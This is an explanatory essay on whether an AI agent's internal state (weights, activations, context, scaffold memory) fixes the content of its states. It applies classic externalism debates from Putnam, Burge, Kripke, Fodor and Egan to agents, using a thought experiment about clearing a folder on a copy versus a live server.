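# Whether an AI agent's internal state fixes what its states are about

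## What would it mean for an agent's inside to fix its relations to the world?

Internalism and externalism are rival views about content, which is what a mental state is about or what it presents as being so. For example, the beliefs that it is raining and that it is sunny have different contents. Internalists hold that two thinkers who are exactly alike on the inside must have mental states with the same contents. Externalists hold that the contents could differ, because they depend partly on a thinker's surroundings or history. Philosophers developed the dispute for human beings, mostly from the 1970s onwards, and have not settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* cites a 2009 poll of analytic philosophers in which 51.1% accepted or leaned toward externalism, 20% endorsed internalism, and the rest gave other answers.

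The same dispute arises over AI agents, for which engineers can actually make an exact inner duplicate. An engineer can copy a model file and run both copies on the same text in two places. The two camps disagree about whether the copies must then believe, want and refer to the same things.

### The parts of an agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's *weights* are the numbers set by training, which normally stay the same while the model runs. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from those weights and a particular input.

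The input comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of context, which covers all the input and output tokens that the model can attend to at once. This span is called the *context window*.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model becomes an agent only when the surrounding software supplies at least memory across calls and tools for acting. This software, the *scaffold* (many engineers call it the harness), sends the model a prompt, runs whatever command the model returns, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the client program in a coding assistant rebuilds the entire context for every call from standing instructions,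 tool definitions and the message history, and the model keeps nothing between calls. The scaffold therefore holds everything such an agent retains from one step to the next.

The *environment* is what lies outside the scaffold, such as the code an agent is repairing or the server that holds it. Gertler and colleagues concede that the boundary around the scaffold is not always sharp, and where the agent itself ends is a separate dispute.

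### Content, vehicle, relation

Suppose an operator tells an agent to clear a folder, and a tool returns a listing with no files in it. Some pattern of activations now presumably carries the information that the folder is empty. *That the folder is empty* is the content, and the pattern is the *vehicle*, the physical or computational item that carries the content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same picture, in which a representation is a state inside an agent that has content or stands in for something, often a part of the environment, and the activation of hidden units in a neural network is a typical internal state. One content can have many vehicles. A line in a notes file could also carry this content, and so could quite different activations in another company's model.

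A *behaviour-relevant relation* is a relation between an agent and its surroundings that someone uses to explain what the agent does. For example, wanting is such a relation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to want an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if one's beliefs were true. By that standard, the agent wants the folder empty when it is disposed to issue commands that would empty it if its information about the folder were right. The question is whether the agent's internal state settles which folder it wants empty. Many people will doubt that a language model wants anything, but they can ask the same question about a thinner relation, such as tracking or referring.

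### Supervenience

Philosophers replace the loose words "settle" and "fix" with the term *supervenience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same colours in the same places, but it is not by El Greco and is worth much less at auction. The arrangement of colours therefore supervenes on the molecules, while authorship does not.

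For agents, let B(x) be the facts about agent x that someone proposes as the base, and let C(x) be the contents of x's states. Then C supervenes on B if and only if:

**for all possible x and y, if B(x) = B(y), then C(x) = C(y).**

Once the base is given, the contents of the agent's states can be only one way. Internalists accept this for a base that includes only what is inside the agent, and externalists deny it.

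One possible x and one possible y with B(x) = B(y) and C(x) ≠ C(y) are enough to refute the claim. They don't have to actually exist, because the formula covers all possible cases. For the same reason, no number of pairs that match in both B and C can prove the claim. Any theory that reduces content to facts about the brain implies that content supervenes on those facts, so one good counterexample to supervenience is enough to reject the theory, whatever its details. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a story about physically identical people on two planets, is the best-known attempt at such a counterexample.

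Supervenience is a pattern of covariation and explains nothing by itself. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, points out that the area of a circle supervenes on its radius and the radius on the area, though the two cannot each make the other what it is. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 even supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because the sum never varies. An internalist who had proved supervenience would therefore still need a *metasemantic theory*, an account of what gives a state the content it has. To show that the base does not fix content, an externalist needs only to show that content can vary while the base stays the same.

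A supervenience claim can also be made trivially true by including too much in its base. Every set of facts supervenes on itself, so a claim whose base already includes the facts about content can't fail. A claim whose base includes the whole state and history of the universe is nearly as safe. Enlarging a base never makes a true claim false, because two cases that agree on the larger set of facts also agree on the smaller one. The interesting claims have small bases, and whoever proposes one has to describe its base without using words like "means" or "is about".

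### Five candidate bases

For an AI agent the candidates fall into a rough order, each adding something to the one before:

1. the weights;
2. the weights, plus the current activations and the text in the context window;
3. all of these, plus the memory that the scaffold stores;
4. all of these, plus the agent's present surroundings;
5. all of these, plus the history of its training and the community whose language it uses.

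In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) trace a similar progression in engineering, where developers have moved capabilities outward from weights to context to harness. They are interested in reliability and decline to draw conclusions about where a mind ends.

A model's weights alone do not fix what its states are about. Suppose a model receives an empty folder listing in one run and reports that there is nothing to do, then receives a listing of forty files in another run and issues a delete command. Its weights are the same in both runs, but if it represents anything about the folder, it represents different things. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as factuality. It finds that a statement on the non-factual side could move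 to the factual side after a few turns of conversation, or the other way round. Information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed where it was, but this does not show that the weights fix what such general knowledge is about, because that claim would have to hold in all possible cases. The weights do fix a rule that leads from inputs to outputs.

An agent's performance evidently depends on its scaffold as well as its weights. Gertler and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 programming tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another. The gap is about five tasks, and the comparison didn't match computing effort, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

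The claim is worth taking seriously once the base includes activations and context. The activations add no independent fact, since the model computes them from the weights and the text, but they are included because they are the most likely vehicles of content. Some philosophers would add nothing more to the base. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes Søgaard as a strong internalist who argues from the distribution of vectors inside language models that the models represent meanings.

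Scaffold memory complicates any account that counts only an agent's current text and activations as its inside. Imagine two agents at the same step with the same text and the same activations. One of them also has a stored note, not yet read, warning that customers still need the folder. The note has no effect yet, since, as *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) observes of agents on a social network, information outside the context window has no influence on the current call. Three steps later, the scaffold may fetch the note, and that agent may stop. Stalnaker's kind of definition suggests that the two agents already differ in what they believe if one counts dispositions over the whole task, but not if one counts only the next output.

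The agent's present surroundings are the first item on the list that nearly everyone would call external. They include the machine a tool connects to and the files actually on it.

The case for adding history comes from Donald Davidson's swampman, an exact replica of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Davidson held that the replica would have no thoughts, because nothing in its past connects its states to the things they would be about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that he never explains why anyone should accept this. A machine version would be a file of random numbers that happens to match, bit for bit, the weights of a trained model. Such a case matters most for teleosemantics, which ties the content of a state to its function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets out this theory. It also reports that Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who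 writes on representation, accepts that a swampman would not *immediately* have settled content, which seems to leave room for it to gain content later. The case for adding the language community is that the meaning of a speaker's word can depend on how other people use it, whatever the speaker knows.

The steps are ordered for convenience, and the formula allows skipping one. A teleosemanticist, for example, may want to include training history in the base but leave out present surroundings.

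### Causing and constituting

Internalists agree that the environment influences an agent, so this is not in dispute. They accept, for example, that the files on a disk determine what the listing tool returns, that the listing enters the context window, and that it affects the agent's activations.

Internalists accept that the world can cause an agent's states to have the content they do, but they deny that a relation to the world is part of what it is to have that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with two medical examples. Radiation can cause cancer, but anyone whose body was in the same condition would also have cancer, whatever the cause. A mosquito bite, by contrast, has to be made by a mosquito. If a surgeon made a mark on the skin that no examination could tell from a real bite, it still would not be a mosquito bite. Internalists think content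 is like cancer in this respect, while externalists think at least some content is like the bite.

An experiment to test whether an agent's internal state fixes what its states are about has to keep the internal state the same and vary what lies outside it. Changing the files and watching the agent's behaviour change shows only that the environment causes inner states, which both sides already believe.

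### The folder

In each of two runs, an operator tells an agent, "Clear the exports folder," and the agent calls its listing tool and gets back forty file names. The tool reaches a disposable copy of a server, which engineers will erase tonight, in the first run and the live server in the second. The two listings match character for character, and any random choices in producing text come out the same way.

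Gertler and colleagues count the sandbox, the barrier that limits what an agent's commands can access, as part of the scaffold. If the two runs differed in a sandbox setting, their scaffolds would differ and the agents would not be full duplicates. The example therefore assumes that the scaffolds are identical, down to the address that the tool contacts, and that the network beyond them sends the traffic to different machines.

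| | Disposable copy | Live server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the same | the same |
| Context window | instruction and forty file names | the same |
| Activations | the same | the same |
| Stored memory, tools, permissions | the same | the same |
| Training history, language community | the same | the same |
| Next output | a command to delete the files | the same |
| Machine at the other end | a copy due for erasure | the server that customers use |
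| Result of the command | forty spare copies vanish | forty customer files vanish |
| What the agent's states are about | disputed | disputed |

If the last row differs, the pair refutes the three smallest bases, because the two runs have the same weights, activations, context and stored memory. The pair cannot refute a base that includes present surroundings, since those differ between the runs. It also cannot show whether history matters, because both runs share one history. Testing that would require a case like the accidental weights.

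Externalists and internalists can disagree about whether the last row differs. Suppose that a customer uploads a forty-first file to the live server a second after the listing. A state with the content *the exports folder holds forty files* is now true in the run on the copy and false in the run on the live server. The externalist can explain this by saying that the states concern different folders, so they have different conditions for being true. The internalist can reply that both states have the same content, which is true in one place and false in another, much as "it is raining" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo. On that reply, both agents represent something like *the folder that my tools reach holds forty files*, which would be *narrow content*, the kind that duplicates always share.

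Part of the externalist's case is easy to make. Believing something *of* a particular folder plainly requires that folder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats beliefs of this sort as fairly straightforwardly external. It also sets knowledge aside, since nobody can know that a folder is safe to clear unless it is safe. The controversial cases are beliefs that a speaker would report with a "that" clause, such as the belief that exports are temporary files. The difference between the two servers may not affect the content of these beliefs, so an externalist must argue that this difference, or some other difference outside the agent, sometimes does.

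## Why think that identical insides can have different contents?

The classic arguments for externalism concern human speakers. They keep a speaker's internal state the same and change his physical surroundings, how other people use a word, or the past events that connect a name to its bearer.

### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) attacks two assumptions that he finds throughout the theory of meaning. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that a word must have the same extension for any two speakers in the same psychological state.

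His counterexample, which Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, develops at greater length, is a planet called Twin Earth. It is like Earth down to copies of people and their English, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H2O. The liquid has a long chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. The year is 1750, when no chemist on either planet knows what the local liquid consists of. Oscar lives on Earth, his copy lives on Twin Earth, and both call what they drink "water". The argument then runs as follows:

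1. Oscar and his twin are in the same psychological state.
2. Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ, while his twin's word is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine the extension of his words.
4. Meaning does determine extension, so the two words differ in meaning as well, and psychological state does not determine meaning either.

"Psychological state" here has a narrow sense and covers only states that a subject could be in even if no one else existed. Being jealous of a rival does not count, because the rival must exist.

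The second premise is the contentious one, because someone could say that in 1750 "water" applied to both liquids and that chemists later narrowed it. Putnam replies that a speaker who explains the word by pointing at a glass means whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that he and others have called "water". It may take a long scientific investigation to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. An English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, and his successors could correct him without changing the word's meaning.

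Many internalists reject the intuition behind this premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports Eddy Zemach's objection that pointing at samples in 1750 could not have singled out H2O, so Putnam merely stipulated that it did. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might be a kind of water. On a descriptive reading, "water" means something like *the colourless, drinkable liquid that boils at 100 °C*, so XYZ is water too and the example fails. McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that externalism needs essentialism to support Putnam's intuition. Essentialism is roughly the view that a substance has an underlying nature that makes it what it is.

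Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, does not argue that XYZ is not water, because he finds this more obvious than any argument for it could be. He says that anyone who counts XYZ as water must treat lookalikes of aluminium and helium the same way. This is a fair challenge, since few people would accept a lookalike metal as aluminium. But it relies on how people are inclined to classify things, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimental tests of such stories have produced conflicting intuitions.

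*‘Water’ and ‘Water’* (2025) raises a less familiar objection. Putnam asks whether *the word* "water" changes its meaning between planets, so he needs both Oscars to utter the same word. It cannot be the same word because of its meaning, since he holds that the meanings differ, and pronunciation is a poor criterion because Oscar with a croaky voice still says "water". The objection damages how Putnam states his conclusion more than it helps internalism, because supervenience is about whether two duplicates' states have the same contents, even if the duplicates do not share a word.

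In other examples, Putnam argues that a word's extension can depend on the speaker's community. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he says "elm", the word is true only of elms. He explains this by a *division of linguistic labour*, in which most speakers rely on a few who can tell the things apart. His "elm" and "beech" differ in extension because of these experts, whereas in the water example the extensions differ because of the liquids themselves, since nobody in 1750 was an expert on the chemistry of water.

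### From words to thoughts

Putnam's conclusion is about what words mean, and he lets the reader suppose that the two Oscars have exactly the same thoughts. *Problem Set 06*, a university philosophy assignment, quotes him later admitting that he had been unsure what the conclusion implied for the philosophy of mind. An internalist about thought could accept his whole argument and say that the two Oscars think the same thing in words that refer to different liquids.

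Burge closes this gap by looking at how people report thoughts. He changes the story so that scientists on each planet know the chemistry of their liquid, while Adam and his twin do not. Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. Anyone who replaces "water" in that report with "H2O", or with "the liquid that covers two-thirds of the earth", may turn a true report into a false one. Philosophers call this an *oblique* occurrence of the word. In Burge's view, a word in such a position does more than pick out a liquid. It specifies how Adam thinks of it, and so the content of his hope. A true report of the twin's hope needs a new word, "twater". The contents therefore differ, although the two men match in behaviour, dispositions and experience. (Their bodies contain different liquids, but Burge points out that aluminium would serve as well as water.)

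The difference can affect whether a belief is true. Suppose someone tells each man, "Water lacks oxygen," and each believes it. Adam's belief is false, but his twin's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen.

Burge gives two reasons for denying that the twin has thoughts about water. The twin has never had contact with water, or with anyone who had, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. And if he did have it, many of his ordinary beliefs would be false while Adam's were true, though both men formed their beliefs in parallel and equally successful ways.

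In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) accepts Burge's conclusion but rejects both reasons for it. The first relies on a theory of how people acquire concepts, but Burge does not defend that theory. The second assumes that people who are equally successful must have equally true beliefs. If the liquid near Oscar were XYZ, his belief that there is water nearby would be false, but he could drink the XYZ and do just as well.

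Dierig's repair starts from a principle of Kripke's: a normal speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it says. Dierig extends the principle to translated sentences and argues in four steps:

1. The twin assents to "There is water within one kilometre", and his sentence is true, because causal chains link his word to XYZ.
2. The English sentence spelled the same way is false of his surroundings, because XYZ is not water.
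3. Translation preserves truth value, so the English sentence does not translate the twin's.
4. "There is twater within one kilometre" does translate it, so his assent shows a belief about twater and gives no ground for ascribing one about water.

Oscar and his twin would have matching beliefs after all if each had both the water belief and the twater belief, even if the twin had no means of expressing the water belief. Dierig finds no good reason to ascribe both beliefs to each of them. If sharing the same images and ways of recognising things were enough for sharing beliefs, anyone who can't tell elms from beeches would believe that a tree is a beech whenever he believed it was an elm. Dierig adds that, for economy, we should ascribe fewer beliefs when nothing else favours ascribing more.

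He admits that he has not defended four assumptions: that XYZ is not water, that a causal theory of reference is right for "water", that Kripke's principle holds, and that translation preserves truth value. An internalist who reads "water" descriptively denies the first, so the repair won't persuade anyone who never shared Putnam's intuition. It is a bigger problem for those who accept Putnam's point about words but still hope to show that internal states fix the contents of thoughts.

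Brian Loar offers them a reply, which Dierig also discusses. Suppose Pierre hears in French that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to London and finds it pretty, and never realises that the two names refer to one city. Two of his beliefs now make "Pierre believes that London is pretty" true, and Loar takes them to have different contents. He concludes that the words after "believes that" are an unreliable guide to psychological content, so "water" and "twater" might report the same content. Dierig answers that his own denial covers every content that "there is water within one kilometre" could report. Loar has still identified something the twins might share, but its value depends on whether it can explain what they do.

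### Arthritis

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a thought experiment that varies only the community. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

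Burge then imagines the man living the same life from birth up to the moment he tells the doctor of his fear. His body, sensations, dispositions and inner speech are the same, and he hears and speaks the same words. In this version, though, doctors also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. No word there means arthritis, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. Burge concludes that he does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh, or even that he has had arthritis for years. Philosophers have named the wider ailment *tharthritis*. The man believes he has tharthritis in his thigh, and his belief is true.

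The case depends on the intuition that someone who partly misunderstands a word can still have beliefs with the word's ordinary content. If that intuition is correct, the argument isn't limited to words for natural substances. Burge says it would work equally well with words for artefacts, colours, social roles or actions.

Critics dispute this intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tim Crane argues the man has the same dispositions in both situations and therefore the same concept, tharthritis. On Crane's view, the man in the actual world picks the wrong word for what he believes. Nicholas Georgalis also thinks the content is the same in both situations, but he takes it to involve the concept arthritis. Burge concedes that a person who incompletely understands a notion has some other content that more or less captures his understanding, and critics ask why anyone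 should ascribe the ordinary content as well. Dierig sets the case aside because he thinks most participants in the debate consider such intuitions dubious.

If Crane's reply is right, the doctor who says "you can't have arthritis there" contradicts nothing the man believed, yet the man reacts as though he had been wrong about his illness. His reaction is weak evidence for Burge, because someone who learns that he has misused a word may react in much the same way.

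### Names and their past

On Kripke's account, what a name refers to also depends on its history. In a passage that Sider excerpts, Kripke describes a speaker who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman somewhere but can't identify him uniquely. The speaker still refers to Feynman because a chain of communication connects the speaker to him. The chain begins with a "baptism", in which someone attaches the name to its bearer by pointing or by giving a description, and speakers then pass the name along.

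This example has only one speaker, but we can extend it to two. Suppose two people who are identical inside each know only that "Feynman" was a famous physicist. One speaker's chain leads back to Feynman, while the other's, in a different possible history, leads back to another physicist whose parents chose the same name. Both physicists are dead and have left identical traces, so the speakers' present surroundings match too. If Kripke is right, the speakers still refer to different men, and the step from words to thoughts suggests that they also have different beliefs.

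A descriptivist can reply that both think of *the famous physicist I have heard called "Feynman"*. Kripke would grant that a description may fix a name's reference but deny that it must also be the name's meaning. The University of Washington lecture notes *Kripke* quote his complaint that Gottlob Frege, who founded the modern theory of sense and reference, used "sense" both for a name's meaning and for the way its reference is fixed. The intuition may not be universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2004 survey by Machery and others in which most East Asian participants leaned toward the descriptive theory.

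### Which outside facts matter

Burge's treatment of travellers suggests that what a person's belief is about depends on where he acquired his concepts, rather than on his present surroundings. An English speaker who visits Twin Earth and says that water flows in a stream there is mistaken. Suppose that someone moves Adam to Twin Earth in his sleep and sets him down where his twin would have woken. He now has the surroundings his twin would have had and, setting aside the liquid in his body, the same inside. Yet his belief that there is water in the stream is false, while his twin's corresponding belief would have been true, because the two acquired their concepts on different planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Burge's view that a sudden switch of planet would not typically change the contents of a person's thoughts immediately.

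If the externalist intuitions are right, the cases rule out different bases for content:

| Case | The same in both | Different | Base ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins at home | the inside | the local liquid | the inside alone |
| Adam moved in his sleep | the inside and present surroundings | the liquid from which each learned the word | the inside and present surroundings |
| Arthritis | everything except other people's usage and its effects on them | what the community calls "arthritis" | any base without the language community |
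| "Feynman" | the inside, present surroundings and present usage | the man at the start of the chain | any base without history |

Content can also depend only loosely on the environment. *Other Bodies* allows for beliefs about water in a world that has none, if the community's chemical talk is enough to distinguish water from twater. Burge rules out such beliefs for a man who knows no chemistry and has neither water nor fellow speakers. Paul Boghossian challenges externalists with "Dry Earth", where duplicates of ordinary people have the illusion of a clear liquid in their taps. He thinks externalists have to say implausible things about what these people are thinking.

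### "Here", "this" and "water"

Internalists readily accept some kinds of dependence on context. When Putnam and his double each think "I have a headache", each refers to himself, and Putnam does not infer that their concepts of themselves differ. "I", "here" and "this" are *indexicals*, words whose reference shifts with the context of use. In a similar example from Burge, Alfred believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If someone had put an identical-looking but rotten apple in its place, his belief would have been false. Burge thinks that the belief's content is the same in both cases and that only the apple Alfred applies it to differs.

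If "water" worked like an indexical such as "here", Twin Earth would not threaten internalism. Putnam encouraged the comparison by writing that words like "water" have an "unnoticed indexical component", since water has to be the same liquid as the water around here. In *World and Head*, McGinn concludes that Putnam overstated his result. McGinn relies on David Kaplan's distinction between an expression's *character*, the constant rule that gives its reference in each context, and its content in a particular context. Only the content differs between the twins, so only that part of meaning is outside the head.

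Burge objects that if "water" meant *the liquid around here*, an English speaker who travelled to Twin Earth and said "Water flows in that stream" would be speaking truly, because "here" would pick out XYZ. But he speaks falsely, so the reference of "water" does not change with the speaker's location as that of "here" does.

An internalist can try analysing "water" as *the liquid that we call "water"*, where "we" means the speaker's home community even when he is away from it. Burge replies that the twins then speak different languages, and that any word would count as indexical by this standard, since some community could use "bachelor" for all and only male senators. He seems right about the grammar of "water", but it doesn't follow that the twins lack the shared way of thinking that the internalist wanted. The question is still open, since *Why 'Water' is Nearly an Indexical* calls the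 usual dismissals of the indexical view fallacious. It also accepts that such a view needs a public meaning for the word, and that a speaker's private concept can't supply it.

### Words with no Twin Earth case

In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers uses a test to limit the scope of these arguments. He calls a use of an expression *deferential* when its reference depends on how others in the community use the expression. An expression is *Twin-Earthable* if someone can use it non-deferentially while a possible twin makes a corresponding utterance with a different extension. "Water" meets this condition. "Zero" does not, because although another community might use the word for something else, that affects only speakers who let their community settle the reference. Chalmers thinks Putnam's kind of argument also fails for the core uses of "friend", "cause", "two" and "and". If he is right, some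 contents may be narrow even though the arguments succeed in the classic cases. Burge extends the arguments much further, largely because he thinks far more of people's thoughts depend on their community.

Chalmers's twins share their conscious experiences and the functional organisation of their cognitive systems, but may differ physically. One reason he defines them this way is an example from Justin Fisher. The brains of one species need a pulse of cosmic rays every hundredth of a second, while the brains of another work only without them. Two such brains could be physically identical for a moment while one creature was driving and the other was playing the saxophone. Chalmers grants that the creatures would differ mentally, so if momentary physical likeness were enough to make twins, even the content of "zero" could depend on the environment. He therefore retreats to a *dispositional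 internalism*, which requires duplicates also to share their dispositions to pass from one inner state to the next. The environment then matters only through its effect on those dispositions.

### How much of the folder case is indexical?

The agent represents the folder that its tools reach, much as Alfred thinks of the apple in front of him. Burge's own treatment of Alfred therefore supports the internalist's reply about the two runs, and as described, the runs give externalists very little support.

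What the folder's name refers to is slightly more debatable. If "exports" is a proper name, then on Kripke's account it refers to the folder somebody first gave it to. Engineers who clone a server copy the names along with the files, so the name on the disposable copy may still refer to the original folder, or it may count as newly given to the copy. The agent could not tell which from the listing alone.

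A stronger case avoids words like "here" and "this". Suppose that two companies run agents with the same weights, activations and text. At one company, "exports" covers only temporary download files. At the other, it also covers records that the company must keep permanently, though nothing in the agent's text mentions this. Each agent outputs "Exports are temporary files." If the word takes its meaning from the company's usage, the first agent's sentence is true and the second's is false. An internalist can reply, as Crane does about arthritis, that both agents have the same notion and the second uses the wrong word for it. The externalist must also defend the premise that a model trained on the writing of many communities defers to the one company that happens to be running it.

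## Is the content that duplicates share enough to explain behaviour?

If externalists are right about water, arthritis and exports, the agents at the two companies have different beliefs about exports. Yet they will issue the same commands as long as they receive the same text. Internalists base their main positive argument on cases like this. They argue that if a difference in content doesn't affect what anyone does, scientists seem to have no reason to mention it when they explain behaviour.

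### The causal argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Surroundings affect what an agent does next only by affecting its inside, through the inputs it receives.
2. So duplicates that receive the same inputs do the same things.
3. A psychology that explains behaviour should sort mental states by what they contribute to causing it.
4. So it should put duplicates' states in the same class and ignore any content that duplicates do not share.

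With a language model the second step is close to a fact of engineering, as in the two folder runs.

The philosopher Stephen Stich turned the conclusion into a principle of autonomy for psychology. According to his statement of it, quoted in Lancaster University's *The Status of Folk Psychology 2*, a human being and his exact replica share every psychological property. Stich concluded that if psychology is autonomous in this sense, and which belief someone has depends partly on context, then such beliefs have no place in scientific explanations of behaviour.

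Jerry Fodor wanted to keep beliefs. In a 1980 essay that Haugeland reprints in *Mind Design*, he starts from the idea that thinking is computation, and that a computation works on the shapes of symbols and not on what they mean or whether they are true. He calls this the *formality condition*. It implies that two thoughts can differ in content, so far as psychology is concerned, only if the thinker has differently shaped representations. Fodor pictures the senses as devices that write symbols into a computer's memory. The computer runs in the same way if a demon at a typewriter is producing the symbols. Psychologists should therefore study the mind as if nothing outside it mattered, a strategy he calls *methodological solipsism*. (Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists. Fodor doesn't believe it, and recommends only working as if it were so.)

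Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that took requests to arrange toy blocks, reported where they were and described its plans in something like English. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had set the machine's memory to what it would have held if they did. In Fodor's view, all the program's beliefs were therefore false, and this made no difference to how it ran. An agent whose tool replies all come from a simulator is in much the same position.

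Fodor accepts that this strategy rules out a psychology of knowledge and, strictly speaking, of perception, since nobody can know what is false or see what isn't there. He grants that another science could in principle study how representations relate to the world, but he doubts that anyone will ever have such a science, because the other sciences would first have to describe everything that people can think about.

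One reason to think that the content duplicates share can explain behaviour is Fodor's point that such explanations normally depend on how a person represents things. If John wants to meet a woman who lives next door but believes she is in Latvia, he won't knock on his neighbour's door. Oedipus courts Jocasta because he thinks of her as Jocasta, and he would not court her if he thought of her as his mother.

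These examples show that psychology needs distinctions finer than reference, but not that it can ignore the environment. Burge's reports about water and arthritis also capture how a person thinks of something, and he argues that their contents are wide. Fodor partly concedes the point. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", one thought may be true and the other false, which suggests that the thoughts have different contents. But both men may go to bed for the same reason, and explaining that requires a sense in which they believe the same thing. Fodor recommends classifying beliefs both ways.

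By 1987 Fodor had a more general argument, which Egan (1991) reconstructs in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* Fodor claims that sciences sort things by their causal powers, and that two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow. To show why sorting things another way is a mistake, he invents "H-particles" and "T-particles". Every particle in the universe is an H-particle when a particular dime of his is heads up, and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning the dime over reclassifies every particle without changing what any of them can do. Fodor thinks a scientific psychology would make the same mistake if it classified the beliefs of Adam and his twin differently.

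### Do duplicates behave alike?

An externalist can deny that duplicates behave alike. Adam asks for water, while his twin asks for twater. In the folder example, the same command deletes customers' files for one agent and spare copies for the other. People usually care more about what an agent did than about which command it ran, and descriptions of what it did often mention its surroundings.

Fodor's 1980 essay offers an answer. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, she is insulting the man she will marry. A theory of her mind might explain why she is rude, but nobody expects it to explain why she insults her future husband. Psychologists have to find out which descriptions of behaviour reveal its regularities, and Fodor expects these to be descriptions that leave out the person's surroundings.

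In 1987 he tried a stronger reply. If asking for different liquids counts as different behaviour, then the twins' brain states also have different effects, and neurologists would have to classify two identical brains differently. Egan answers with the example of two telephone answering machines that are physically identical and produce the same sounds. On the machine made for single people, the sounds mean "I love you", while on the one at the Isle of View Hotel they give the hotel's name. Linguists would rightly count two different messages, but nobody would infer that the machines have different circuits.

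Egan also rejects the argument's principle that causal powers depend only on a thing's internal make-up. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by its origin. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved again from other ancestors, biologists would call them a new species. Egan quotes Burge's summary, "Causation is local", and his further point that the way a science identifies states may still presuppose facts about the environment. The fourth step of the causal argument therefore doesn't follow from the others, because a psychologist can accept that all causes act through an agent's internal state and still classify states partly by what lies outside the agent.

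But Egan points out that even if the twins behave differently, the externalist still has to show that different mental states explain this better than different surroundings do. In the folder example, the mental states don't seem to explain it better. The two agents sent the same command, but it reached different machines. Once an engineer knows that, a difference in the agents' beliefs adds nothing to the explanation of why customers lost their files.

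### Burge on the theory of vision

Burge's 1986 paper *Individualism and Psychology* shifts the question from what psychology must do to what psychologists already do. His main example is David Marr's theory of early vision, which explains how the visual system works out three-dimensional shapes from two-dimensional images. An image alone never determines the shape, since many different scenes could produce it. According to Marr, the visual system relies on assumptions that happen to hold in our world. One is that if moving points could belong to a single rigid body, they do. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid body, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the body's three-dimensional structure.

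Slightly condensed, Burge's argument runs as follows:

1. Marr's theory classifies some visual states by their content, meaning what they represent.
2. It identifies this content by reference to the things in the subject's environment that normally cause the states.
3. If the normal causes were regularly different, the content would be different.
4. Different objects, perhaps with different optical laws, could have the same effects on the subject's eyes and nervous system.
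5. So a duplicate in such a world would have visual states with different contents, and the theory would classify them differently.

In Burge's example, a certain visual state is normally caused by thin shadows in our world and by cracks of similar size in another. A person here is then in a state that represents a shadow, and his duplicate there is in a state that represents a crack.

Egan attacks the first step. Marr describes visual states in terms of edges and surfaces, but Egan thinks these descriptions only help readers follow the theory. Many of the states stand for features of the retinal image, such as blobs and the ends of lines, rather than objects in the world. Some of the processes take *zero-crossings* as inputs. These mark sudden changes of intensity in the image, and Marr denies that they have any physical meaning of their own. Egan then imagines moving a person with normal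 vision to Burge's other world. The person's visual system would compute the same functions with the same algorithms and nerve cells, so it would be strange if Marr's theory stopped being true of that person on arrival.

On Egan's account, talk of edges and surfaces instead explains how computing a certain function helps a perceiver get about in a particular world, and why it would fail her in another. Gabriel Segal offers internalists another option, that Marr's states do have content but it is narrow. Egan doubts this too, because such content would have to list every possible normal cause of the state, and it is hard to see what that list would explain that the image feature alone wouldn't.

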